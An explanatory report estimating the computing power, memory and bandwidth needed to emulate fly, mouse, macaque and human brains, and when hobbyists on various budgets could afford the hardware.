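# When hobbyists could afford to run animal and human brain emulations

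## What would it take for a private person to run a brain emulation?

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the internal workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain did. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, describes scanning a brain in detail, building a software model from the scan, and running the model on suitable hardware. Sandberg and Bostrom called this a theoretical technology and were writing about human brains.

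Home computers first ran models of much smaller animals. OpenWorm, a community project launched in 2011, put a model of a roundworm online for anyone to explore, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field. The craze began with the fruit fly, after the American research institute HHMI Janelia, Google and their partners published a complete wiring map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord on 3 September 2026. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026) describes the map, and anyone can download the data from HHMI Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome Project Page*. Two days after the map's release, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, working with the AI model GPT-6 Astra, had a model based on it flying around a glass box in the game Minecraft, the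 Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *果蝇版黑客帝国来了* (2026). Before the end of the month, the blogger Webb pointed to hundreds of similar demos in *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome* (2026).

Nobody has uploaded a fly. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the virtual fly demos and found that most of those with public code do not run a full loop from sensation to movement. He is confident that virtual fly brains are not conscious. Webb also thinks the fly is unlikely to be sentient, but is uneasy about what comes next, asking, "what about when it comes from a cat?"

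In most rich countries, a laboratory that experiments on mice or monkeys has an address, a licence and an ethics committee that can stop its work, but an emulation on a home computer has none of these. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, pointed out in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that emulations can be "instantiated several times, stopped, deleted, restored from backups". People can already mistreat a live animal in secret, but they cannot duplicate it a thousand times or send a copy to a friend. Effective supervision therefore depends a good deal on how much computing power an emulation needs. If only a national supercomputing centre can run a mouse emulation, supervising a few dozen such centres would cover most of the problem, but supervising institutions would cover very little if a gaming PC can run one.

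### Neurons, emulations and simulations

Neurons are the brain's signalling cells. Each one keeps a small voltage across its outer membrane, and signals from other neurons raise or lower that voltage. When it crosses a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a millisecond, which travels down a long fibre to the junctions with other neurons. These junctions are called synapses. At most synapses, the spike releases a chemical that shifts the next neuron's voltage towards firing (an excitatory synapse) or away from it (an inhibitory one). A connectome is a map of a brain's neurons and the synapses that join them.

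A simulation of a brain only has to imitate its behaviour, whereas an emulation must also reproduce the internal process that produces it. Sandberg and Bostrom define the two formally. Let x(t) be the complete state of a brain at time t, and I its inputs. The brain's state changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its behaviour is a function of its state, O(t) = g(x(t)). A model has its own state X, rule F and output function G. It simulates the brain if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, its outputs stay within some tolerance of the brain's. It emulates the brain if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

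No model could meet a strict standard of emulation, because networks of as few as three neurons can be chaotic, meaning that tiny differences between two copies grow until they behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, under which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise. The emulation would then behave in a way the original brain might have, though perhaps not exactly as it would have.

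Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may write very much as the diarist did. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent one, because the diary holds far less information than the brain that wrote it. An emulation would find the memory, or report that it was missing. (Many neuroscientists use "simulation" more loosely, for any computer model of brain activity, including networks wired at random that match no individual brain. The word has that wide sense here.)

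*State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web summary of the full report, proposes a minimum standard called a minimal brain emulation. The model must cover nearly all of the brain's neurons, match an accurate connectome at the level of single synapses, and represent the diversity of cell types. Each neuron must be at least a point neuron, a model cell with no spatial structure that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold. The model must also run on the timescale of spikes, which rules out models that track only slow averages of activity. "Nearly all" means 90% of neurons in the full report and 95% in the web summary, a difference too small to affect any hardware estimate.

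This bar is deliberately low. Zanichelli and colleagues say that clearing it makes a model a candidate but does not show that it is faithful. The list omits learning and neuromodulation, the slower chemical signalling by which substances such as dopamine change how neurons respond. Schons, one of the team, argues in his essay *Building Brains on a Computer* that any viable emulation must also include some non-neuronal cells, modulatory systems such as hormones, and wiring that changes with activity. No existing model has all of these. The disagreement affects the cost of running an emulation, because every added mechanism needs more computation and memory. The 2008 roadmap sets out a scale of such levels of detail, and the least and most demanding differ by many orders of magnitude in the computing they require.

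### What a run needs

Anyone who wants to run an emulation needs a connectome, a set of rules and parameters for the neurons in it, and hardware.

In a computer, a connectome is a large table. Mineault describes it as a matrix in which the entry A<sub>ij</sub> is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, negative if the synapses are inhibitory. The matrix for the male fly has nearly 28 billion entries, almost all of them zero.

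The rules determine how each neuron's voltage changes from one moment to the next, and the parameters are the numbers used in those rules. The connectome only partly determines the parameters. It gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not the exact strength or delay of each synapse or the electrical properties of the cells. Schons estimates that even a simple model neuron has 100 to 10,000 parameters. Sandberg and Bostrom hoped that, given a complete database of a brain's parts and the local rules for updating them, builders would not need to understand how the brain works as a whole. They may well be right, but the database is hard to fill. The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, biologists published its wiring in 1986, and any laptop could run a point-neuron model of it. But there is still no convincing emulation of the worm, largely because the best recordings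 capture only about half of its neurons at once.

This section still focuses on hardware because every user has to buy it, while connectomes and fitted parameters can be copied once somebody has made and released them. The reconstruction of the male fly's central nervous system took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, an announcement from the Cambridge laboratory that worked on the map. The student with the Minecraft fly paid for none of that labour. Similarly, a mouse connectome might cost $100 million to make, on Schons's estimate, but after its release other users would pay only the cost of downloading it. The date at which a hobbyist could afford the hardware for a mouse emulation is therefore the earliest date they could run one, because the connectome and parameters must also be available.

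### How big the brains are

Neuron counts are fairly reliable for all the animals of interest, but synapse counts are reliable only for the small ones and are extrapolations for mammals. The neuron counts below come from Zanichelli and colleagues, except for the macaque's, which Suzana Herculano-Houzel's group estimated in 2007 by dissolving brains into a uniform suspension and counting the cell nuclei.

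| Animal | Neurons | Synapses | How uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | about 6,200 | Small. The total shifts with whether junctions with muscles count, and wiring varies a little between genetically identical worms |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain; 166,691 with the nerve cord | about 50 million in the brain | Small for neurons. The synapse total depends on how strictly the detection software is set |
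| Mouse | about 70 million | about 200 billion | Synapses uncertain, perhaps by a factor of two or more |
| Rhesus macaque | about 6.4 billion | 20 to 40 trillion | Synapses assume the same number per neuron as in humans |
| Human | about 86 billion | 250 to 500 trillion | Synapses known only to within a factor of a few |

The fly's larger neuron count comes from the preprint of the September paper, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025). The mouse synapse figure multiplies a density of about 500 million per cubic millimetre by a brain volume of 420 to 460 cubic millimetres. This total is uncertain because the largest densely mapped volume of mouse brain is one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, and other regions differ from it. Zanichelli and colleagues give no human total, so the range in the table is based on a remark by Schons that the average of 600 synapses per neuron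 in one very large simulation is a fifth to a tenth of the real number, which implies 3,000 to 6,000.

A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, a macaque about 90 times as many as a mouse, and a human about 13 times as many as a macaque. The step from fly to mouse is the largest, and it is even larger when measured in synapses, since a mouse has around 4,000 times as many as a fly.

### How to read a computer's specifications

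Computing speed is measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as adding two prices. Nvidia rates its RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card from 2025, at about 105 trillion FLOP/s. Schons estimates that a simple model neuron needs one to ten million FLOP/s, so the 140,000 neurons in a fly's brain would need at most 1.4 trillion, a little over 1% of the card's rated speed.

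A speed figure means little without its precision, the number of bits that the computer uses for each number. Chips do more operations per second on shorter numbers, but the results are less accurate. A 32-bit number carries about seven decimal digits, while a 4-bit number can take only sixteen values. Manufacturers often advertise the speed at the lowest precision, which can be many times the same chip's 32-bit speed.

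Memory holds the data a program needs at hand while it runs. Storing a synapse's strength as a 32-bit number takes four bytes, so the fly's 50 million synapses need 200 megabytes. The mouse's need nearly a terabyte, not counting the record of which neurons each synapse joins. This is consistent with the one to two terabytes that Zanichelli and colleagues estimate for a whole mouse brain. The gaming card has 32 gigabytes, which is enough for the fly's synapse strengths but not the mouse's.

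Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a processor can read from or write to its memory each second. If it is too low, the processor has to wait for data. The RTX 5090 reads about 1.8 terabytes a second, enough to go through its whole memory 56 times. Spiking models usually move forward in steps of a millisecond or less. With one-millisecond steps, a program that read the whole memory at every step would need a thousand passes a second, so it would run about 18 times slower than real time, however fast the arithmetic. Good programs avoid most of this reading, but Schons still regards data movement as the main computational bottleneck.

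A model runs in real time when it takes one second to compute one second of brain activity. When it takes longer, the ratio is called the slowdown factor. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai ran a simplified network with as many neurons as a human brain at a slowdown factor of 120. At that rate, eight hours of sleep would take forty days to compute. A patient hobbyist might accept that, at least for an emulation that does not have to steer a robot or talk to anyone. Too little memory can be a bigger problem than low speed, because a model that does not fit in memory may not run usefully at all.

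### Three budgets

What counts as affordable is partly subjective, so the rest of this report uses three budgets, in 2026 dollars. The first, $3,000, buys a good home computer, and millions of people spend that much on gaming. A committed enthusiast might spend $30,000, about the price of a new car, on a workstation with several graphics cards. Nearly all hobbyists would find $1 million out of reach, but a small company, a university group or a rich individual could afford it. At that price, thousands of organisations that no regulator currently monitors for this purpose could run an emulation.

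Buying a computer is the most private option, since the machine sits in the owner's house, and it can run for years. Renting provides a much larger machine for a much shorter time. At an illustrative $3 an hour for one data-centre processor, $3,000 pays for one processor for about six weeks or a hundred for ten hours. Renting helps a great deal with a brain too large for any home computer, but it leaves a customer account and a payment record with a company that can refuse service.

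People can also pool their machines. Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lend their home computers to simulate proteins, passed a million trillion operations per second in the spring of 2020, more than any supercomputer at the time. Brains are harder to divide among computers than proteins, because neurons in one part of a model need the spikes from other parts within about a millisecond of brain time, while a message between two homes commonly takes ten milliseconds or more. A pool of volunteers' computers could therefore run many separate fly emulations at full speed, but one mouse emulation spread across the same machines would have to run very slowly.

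## How much computation does each level of biological detail need?

Estimates of the computing speed needed to emulate a human brain in real time differ by a factor of more than a trillion trillion. Nearly all of that spread comes from how much biological detail the model includes. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap sets out a scale of eleven levels of detail, adapted from one John Fiala proposed at a 2007 workshop in Oxford.

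Models at levels 1 and 2 represent only what whole brain regions do and how they connect. Level 3 follows the average activity of populations of neurons. Level 4, the spiking network, represents individual neurons, their spikes and the changing state of each synapse. Level 5, electrophysiology, divides each neuron into connected segments called compartments, each with its own voltage and ion channels (protein pores that let charged atoms through the membrane). Level 6, the metabolome, adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules in each compartment. Levels 7 to 9 add the amounts of proteins, then how the proteins assemble into complexes and where in the cell those complexes are. Level 10 models single molecules, and level 11 models quantum interactions.

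Emulating a brain in more detail takes more computation but requires less understanding of brain function. Scientists understand the mechanics of molecules well, but nobody can yet write down what a patch of cortex computes.

Sandberg and Bostrom informally polled the workshop on which level an emulation would need, and the consensus was levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more hopeful about high-level models. Two others suspected that the first emulations would need elements of level 8 or 9, even if mature ones could mostly run at level 4 or 5. Fiala thought that level 4 was the minimum for capturing what is specific to an individual brain, and that a full account of ion channels, chemical signals inside the cell and the randomness of synapses probably required level 6 or deeper. This was the opinion of a small group in 2007, but it is still a reasonable guide to what informed people expect.

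### Multiplying it out

The roadmap's method is a single multiplication:

FLOP/s = number of entities × operations per entity per time step × time steps per second

In a spiking network, the entities are the connections, because they far outnumber the neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10<sup>11</sup> neurons with 10<sup>4</sup> connections each, or 10<sup>15</sup> connections in total. They allow 10 operations per connection per step and one step per millisecond, or 10<sup>3</sup> steps a second, which gives 10<sup>15</sup> × 10 × 10<sup>3</sup> = 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s. The roadmap gives 10<sup>18</sup>, which looks like a slip, since its inputs multiply to ten times as much. The table below has the corrected figure.

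| Level | What the computer updates | Operations per update | Updates per second | FLOP/s for a human brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Neuron populations | 10<sup>13</sup> connections | 1 | 10<sup>2</sup> | 10<sup>15</sup> |
| 4. Spiking network | 10<sup>15</sup> connections | 10 | 10<sup>3</sup> | 10<sup>19</sup> (printed as 10<sup>18</sup>) |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10<sup>15</sup> compartments | 10<sup>3</sup> | 10<sup>4</sup> | 10<sup>22</sup> |
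| 6. Metabolome | 10<sup>18</sup> concentrations | 10<sup>3</sup> | 10<sup>4</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 7. Proteome | 10<sup>19</sup> concentrations | 10<sup>3</sup> | 10<sup>4</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 8. States of protein complexes | 10<sup>20</sup> states | 10<sup>3</sup> | 10<sup>4</sup> | 10<sup>27</sup> |
| 9. Locations of complexes | 10<sup>21</sup> states | 10<sup>3</sup> | 10<sup>6</sup> | 10<sup>30</sup> |
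| 10. Single molecules | 10<sup>25</sup> molecules | 10<sup>3</sup> | 10<sup>15</sup> | 10<sup>43</sup> |

Two of the inputs at level 4 are open to question, and correcting them changes the total in opposite directions. A human brain probably has 250 to 500 trillion synapses, a quarter to half as many as the roadmap assumes. The time step of one millisecond is coarse. Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that a model may have to resolve times shorter than 0.4 to 1.4 milliseconds to capture the timing of spikes, and modellers commonly use steps of 0.1 milliseconds. With both changes the total is 2.5 to 5 × 10<sup>19</sup>, so the order of magnitude does not change.

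The electrophysiology figure may be ten times too high. The roadmap gives the cost as 10<sup>3</sup> operations per compartment per millisecond, which comes to 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s. The printed 10<sup>22</sup> follows only if each compartment needs that many operations at every 0.1-millisecond step. An appendix to the roadmap gives 1.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> for a very similar model, but seems to treat a cost per millisecond as a cost per second. Multiplying by 1,000 to correct this gives 1.2 × 10<sup>21</sup>, which supports the 10<sup>21</sup> figure.

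That number of operations per millisecond comes from a 2004 comparison of neuron models by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich. He counted how many operations it takes to advance each model neuron by a millisecond, and how many features of real neurons' behaviour each model can reproduce. The integrate-and-fire neuron, one of the simplest point neurons, takes 5 operations and reproduces 3 features. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a set of equations from 1952 for the flow of sodium and potassium through the membrane, takes 1,200 and reproduces 19. Izhikevich's own model, which has only two variables, takes 13 and reproduces 21.

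So a model can produce realistic spikes with about a hundredth of the computation needed to simulate the membrane realistically, although nothing in Izhikevich's equations corresponds to a particular ion channel. The saving may be smaller than it looks. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that his model's behaviour can change with the size of the time step, and that running it accurately may take hundreds or thousands of operations per millisecond.

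In a spiking network that updates every synapse at every step, the choice of neuron model hardly changes the total computation. Modelling all 86 billion human neurons with the full Hodgkin–Huxley equations, without dividing them into compartments, would add about 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s to a total of 10<sup>19</sup>. The neurons require much more computation when the modeller divides each one into thousands of compartments.

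The estimates for level 6 and below are cruder. The metabolome figure is for a computer that updates all 10<sup>18</sup> concentrations ten thousand times a second, but much of a cell's chemistry is slow. Gene expression, for example, takes minutes to hours, and Sandberg and Bostrom accept that a model could update it far less often than a voltage. If ten updates a second were enough for every concentration at level 6, the computation needed would fall from 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>22</sup>. Some concentrations surely change faster than that, so the amount needed is probably somewhere in between.

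### From humans to other animals

Sandberg and Bostrom estimate the computing demand for each animal by multiplying the human demand by the ratio of the animal's synapse count to a human's. They put this ratio at 14% for the macaque, 3% for the cat, 0.26% for the rat and 0.1% for the mouse. At the level of the spiking network, a macaque would need 1.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s, a cat 3 × 10<sup>17</sup>, a rat 2.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> and a mouse 10<sup>16</sup>.

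These shares are rough. They come from a 2007 study by Christopher Johansson and Anders Lansner of the neocortex, the folded outer part of a mammal's brain, so they leave out the cerebellum, which holds about four-fifths of human neurons. Whole-brain counts give somewhat lower shares, about 7% for the macaque and 0.04 to 0.08% for the mouse. A factor of two makes little difference to the estimated dates.

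Whether cost follows synapse count at all is a better question, and it depends on how the programmer handles the synapses. The roadmap reproduces a formula for the work needed to compute one second of brain activity:

work = c<sub>U</sub> × N / dt + c<sub>P</sub> × F × N × p

N is the number of neurons, dt the time step, F the average firing rate and p the number of synapses per neuron. c<sub>U</sub> is the computation needed to update one neuron once, and c<sub>P</sub> is the computation needed to carry one spike across one synapse. Suppose each neuron fires once a second on average, has 10,000 synapses, and is updated every 0.1 milliseconds. Each second, it then needs 10,000 updates, and its spikes cross 10,000 synapses. Updating a neuron takes more computation than carrying a spike across a synapse, so the updates take up most of the computation.

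This contradicts the level 4 calculation, where synapses account for nearly all the computation. The results differ because the formula counts a synapse only when a spike crosses it, while the roadmap's table counts every synapse at every time step. The formula's approach, which programmers call event-driven, needs less computation. It works when a synapse's state follows a simple curve between spikes, because the program can wait for the next spike and then calculate the state from the curve.

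Scaling by neuron count and scaling by synapse count give similar answers for mammals. A mouse has about 2,900 synapses per neuron and a human has 3,000 to 6,000, so a mouse has 0.08% as many neurons as a human and a similar percentage of the synapses. The two methods give different answers for insects. A fruit fly's brain has only about 360 synapses per neuron, so scaling down from a human by synapses alone would underestimate the computation its neurons need.

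### Two models counted operation by operation

Zanichelli and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2025 with two specific models instead of general levels. Using a method from a 2014 paper by Michael Skocik and Lyle Long, they counted the arithmetic operations needed to advance a model's equations by one step, then multiplied by the number of steps in a second and by the number of neurons or synapses.

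Their simpler model has leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, whose voltage drifts back to a resting value when no input arrives. Each incoming spike produces a current that rises and decays along a fixed curve. The more complex model has Hodgkin–Huxley neurons with five compartments, enough to represent some of the processing in a neuron's branches. Its synapses also have short-term plasticity. Spikes use up a synapse's resources, which recover within seconds, so the synapse's strength depends on its recent activity.

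The web summary by Zanichelli and colleagues puts the demand at roughly 5 to 10 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for a mouse and 10<sup>19</sup> for a human, and the full report specifies 16-bit operations. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition*, quotes more exact values from the project's data files. A five-compartment neuron takes 3.45 million FLOP/s and a synapse with short-term plasticity takes 80,000, or 8 operations at each of 10,000 steps. With 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, the neurons need 3.0 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s and the synapses 1.36 × 10<sup>19</sup>. The total is 1.39 × 10<sup>19</sup>, and 98% of it goes to synapses. (The post's author had the AI model Claude write most of the appendix that contains these values, but the arithmetic is easy to check and it holds.)

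A chart caption in the full report gives a misleadingly low figure for the mouse, about 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, which is some fifty to a hundred times less than the figure in the web summary. The caption's figure is based on 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s per neuron, which does come to roughly 10<sup>14</sup> for 70 million neurons but evidently leaves out the synapses.

The larger figures are only as accurate as the synapse counts used to calculate them. At 80,000 FLOP/s per synapse, a mouse with 200 billion synapses would need 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s, a little above the published range, and a human with 250 to 500 trillion synapses would need 2 to 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s.

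The 2008 and 2025 estimates for a human agree at about 10<sup>19</sup>, partly by luck. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed six times as many synapses as the 2025 calculation used, but updated them a tenth as often. The agreement still shows that five compartments per neuron add almost no computation when the program updates every synapse at every step. The roadmap's electrophysiology level needs so much more computation because it has some 10,000 compartments per neuron.

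Event-driven code needs much less computation because it updates synapses only when spikes arrive. *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition* estimates that handling one spike at one synapse takes about 100 operations. At an average of one spike a second, each synapse needs 100 FLOP/s instead of 80,000, and all the human synapses together need 1.7 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s. The neurons still need 3.0 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, because the variables in the Hodgkin–Huxley equations change continuously, so their updates can't be skipped. The total falls about 44-fold, to 3.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, and neurons account for 95% of it. After allowing for overheads, the post estimates a 10- to 50-fold reduction. Zanichelli and colleagues also expect large savings, but warn that they shrink in dense networks with high firing rates, where keeping track of all the events becomes a burden.

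Both of the 2025 models leave out long-term learning, neuromodulators and glia, the brain's non-neuronal support cells. Sandberg and Bostrom expected that if an emulation's synapses never changed, so that it could not learn, it would be "a severely confused mind, trapped in anterograde amnesia", unable to form new memories.

Long-term learning may not add much computation. *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition* estimates that it would increase the total by a factor of about two, or five at worst, since most of the processes involved are slow. Neuromodulators could add even less. They spread through the fluid between cells, so a program could track them on a grid. By the roadmap's formula, cubes 10 micrometres wide would divide a human brain into 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> cubes (the roadmap prints 10<sup>18</sup>, another error), about a hundred times fewer than the synapses.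 Following a hundred substances in every cube, with ten operations each and a hundred steps a second, would take about 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. The hard part is finding out what each substance does to each type of neuron. The same lack of knowledge makes it difficult to estimate how much computation glia would need.

### Matching what a brain can do

In 2020 Joe Carlsmith, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, published *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* He concluded that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain does, given the right software. This number often appears in discussions of brain emulation, and it is ten thousand times lower than the estimates for a spiking network.

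Carlsmith was asking how much computation software needs to match a person at tasks such as chess, conversation and cooking, which it could do without working like a brain inside. Hans Moravec's older estimate, which Sandberg and Bostrom list in an appendix, is a clear example of this reasoning. Moravec looked at how many instructions a computer needs to process an image as the retina does, then scaled up from the retina to the whole brain and arrived at 10<sup>14</sup> instructions a second. A program that detects edges as well as a retina does not emulate the retina, because it doesn't simulate the retina's cells.

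People confuse the two kinds of estimate because both have names like "the computing power of the human brain" and use the same units. The roadmap's appendix lists both in one table, with Moravec's number in the same column as figures for modelling individual proteins.

The same confusion can arise in forecasts of digital minds. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) predicts how many AI systems will have traits such as stable goals and a coherent personality. One of his two methods converts a share of the world's supply of AI chips into a number of individuals. Most of the systems he has in mind are virtual friends, assistants and game characters, which have no brain to copy. For those, it makes sense to use a conversion rate based on performance, of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for a human-sized mind, or 10<sup>12</sup> for a mouse-sized one if the computation needed scales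 with synapses. But his category of avatars, AI stand-ins for people, most of them dead, includes both uploads and systems trained on a person's records, and the hardware needed for a single upload might run ten thousand of the trained systems.

The mistake would be just as large for a hobbyist. An RTX 5090, a gaming card rated at 105 trillion FLOP/s, appears able to run a hundred mice at 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s each. At the spiking network's 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s, it could run one mouse at a hundredth of real time.

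The low figures can be right for an emulation, though. About the simplest model that would still count as one has integrate-and-fire neurons that need 5 operations per millisecond, and synapses that need 10 operations when a spike arrives and none otherwise. If neurons fire once a second on average, a mouse needs about 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s and a human 3 to 5 × 10<sup>15</sup>. These are close to the performance figures because one of Carlsmith's methods uses almost the same calculation, multiplying the number of spikes crossing synapses each second by a small number of operations. If such a simple model would be faithful, then numbers near 10<sup>12</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> are a lower limit on the arithmetic. A real machine rated at that speed would run far below it, because it also has to fetch each synapse from memory.

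### Which level is enough?

The disagreement is about what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that one level of a system can be simulated without simulating the finer detail below it. A program that emulates an old games console can copy the console's memory and logic without the currents in its transistors, because the currents affect the logic only by switching bits on or off. Turbulent fluids have no such level, because small eddies keep changing large ones. If brains can be separated at the level of spikes and synapses, a spiking network could be a true emulation. If the highest level at which they can be separated is that of molecules, a spiking network can't be an emulation, even if it is tuned to look lifelike.

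There is decent evidence for a line near the top of the workshop's range. A 2006 review by Andreas Herz and colleagues, which the roadmap cites, found that neuron models with a few compartments can account for most of the computations whose biological role is known. Some kinds of processing in dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's inputs, were a possible exception. Zanichelli and colleagues report that two to five compartments are thought to be enough in many situations, though others in the field expect to need hundreds.

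However, stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it senses. This is good evidence against level 3, which averages neurons together, but not against level 4. The chemistry of synapses is a more serious concern, because biologists have identified about 200 chemical species that take part in strengthening and weakening them. Many of these may be redundant, with several pathways doing the same few jobs. If so, a few variables per synapse could represent them all.

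The computation needed may also depend on how long the emulation has to stay faithful. *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition* argues that the rules for neural firing, which operate over milliseconds to seconds, are fairly robust, since people who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak. The rules for learning look more delicate. Benzodiazepines impair memory formation, and changing one amino acid in a single enzyme measurably affects how people think. According to the post, an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules would probably resemble the original person on a long course of drugs.

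This is plausible, but it does not quite show that the model must contain molecules. If a drug works by halving the rate at which synapses strengthen, a spiking network can represent that by halving one number. Molecular detail becomes unavoidable only if the chemistry does something that no short list of adjustable numbers can reproduce. Hormones, sleep and stress make this more likely, because they change the chemistry from hour to hour and the numbers would have to change with it. A few minutes of mouse behaviour may well need only level 4, while a year of a person's life could need something closer to level 6. (Whether experience requires more detail than behaviour does is a separate problem.)

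Experiments could settle much of this. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest modelling a small nervous system at the highest resolution possible, then simplifying the model step by step until its behaviour noticeably changes. Any detail removed before that point was unnecessary. Existing computers are fast enough for this. The roadmap's metabolome figure works out at 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s per human synapse. At that rate, the roundworm's 6,200 synapses would need about 6 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s, which is within the rated speed of one gaming card. The fly's 50 million would need 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, which would require a large data centre.

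The weak point of this test is that if the reference model is wrong about the biology, simplified versions that match it will be wrong too. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want researchers to collect wiring data, molecular data and activity recordings from the same individual worms, zebrafish larvae and flies. Researchers could then model each animal at several levels of detail and compare the predictions with the living animal.

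Researchers could test the models by switching chosen neurons on or off with light, a technique called optogenetics, and seeing which models predict what happens next. Recording an undisturbed animal would not be enough, because many different sets of parameters can produce the same activity. If five compartments per neuron predict the response no better than one, and adding metabolites does not help either, the case for level 4 becomes strong, at least for that species. If a detailed model did worse, that would be weaker evidence, because there might not be enough data to fit its extra parameters.

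No existing benchmark can do this. ZAPBench, one of the most advanced, scores models on how well they use 10 seconds of activity from more than 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish to predict the next 30 seconds. Its recordings sample each neuron about once a second, which is too slow to show individual spikes, so a model could score well even if its spikes were completely wrong.

### Demands for a mouse, a macaque and a human

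Until somebody runs such experiments, it is sensible to plan with the workshop's range of levels 4 to 6. The table gives the computing speed needed to run one animal in real time, rounded to powers of ten, using the roadmap's synapse shares for the mouse and the macaque. The spiking-network row also covers the 2025 model with five compartments per neuron. Event-driven code could reduce that model's computation by a factor of 10 to 50. The least demanding point neurons could need as little as 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s for a mouse, 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> for a macaque and 3 to 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> for a human. The 2025 estimates are for 16-bit operations, while the roadmap's table specifies no precision. All the figures count only arithmetic, so a real computer would need a higher rated speed than shown.

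| Level of detail | Mouse (FLOP/s) | Macaque (FLOP/s) | Human (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network, every synapse updated at every step | 10<sup>16</sup> | 10<sup>18</sup> | 10<sup>19</sup> |
| Electrophysiology, about 10,000 compartments per neuron | 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>19</sup> | 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup> | 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Metabolome, every concentration updated at every step | 10<sup>22</sup> | 10<sup>24</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> |

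## Why are memory and data movement the hard part, and what could ease it?

The figures in that table leave out memory. For a mammal's brain, fetching each synapse's strength and destination takes much longer than the arithmetic. A gaming PC has too little memory to hold an emulated mouse brain and too little bandwidth to read it in real time. Good software can make up most of the shortfall in speed, but much less of the shortfall in memory capacity.

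### How much memory a mouse needs

A mouse brain has about 2.2 × 10<sup>11</sup> synapses. A simple program uses eight bytes for each synapse, four to identify the receiving neuron and four for the synapse's strength, so all of them take up about 1.8 terabytes. An RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory, so storing them would take 55 cards.

Other estimates are close to this. Zanichelli and colleagues allow 15 to 30 kilobytes for each of the mouse's 70 million neurons, for a total of one to two terabytes. With 2,900 synapses per neuron, that is 5 to 10 bytes per synapse. At the same rate per neuron, a human brain's 86 billion neurons would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes). Schons thinks the simplest model of a mouse would need about 20 graphics processors and a human 20,000. This is consistent with the memory estimates, since 20 data-centre processors with 80 to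 100 gigabytes each hold roughly two terabytes.

Knight and Nowotny (2020), in *Larger GPU-accelerated brain simulations with procedural connectivity*, estimate that a mouse brain has around 10<sup>12</sup> synapses, which would need eight terabytes. That is more than four times the estimate used here.

More detailed models need more memory, though at first not much more. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate 8,000 terabytes for a human spiking network with 10<sup>15</sup> connections, 10,000 for the electrophysiology level and a million for the metabolome. The electrophysiology level, with 10,000 compartments per neuron, needs at least a hundred times as much computation as the spiking network but only a quarter more memory. The difference in memory is small partly because they allow only one byte for each of ten variables in a compartment, and nothing for recording which compartments connect. With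 the 32-bit variables that Zanichelli and colleagues assume, the compartments alone would take 40,000 terabytes for a human and a thousandth of that, 40 terabytes, for a mouse.

Setting up a network can take more memory than running it. *Multi-GPU SNN Simulation with Static Load Balancing* (2021) reports that BSim, a simulator that runs on graphics cards, used up to 200 gigabytes of the computer's main memory for temporary tables before loading the network onto the cards. Newer software can avoid this by building the network directly in the card's memory.

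### Reading it fast enough

A program that updates every synapse once a millisecond has to read all 1.8 terabytes a thousand times a second, or 1.8 petabytes a second. An RTX 5090 can read 1.8 terabytes a second, so running in real time would take about a thousand cards. At ten operations per synapse per step, the arithmetic comes to 2.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, the rated speed of only 21 cards.

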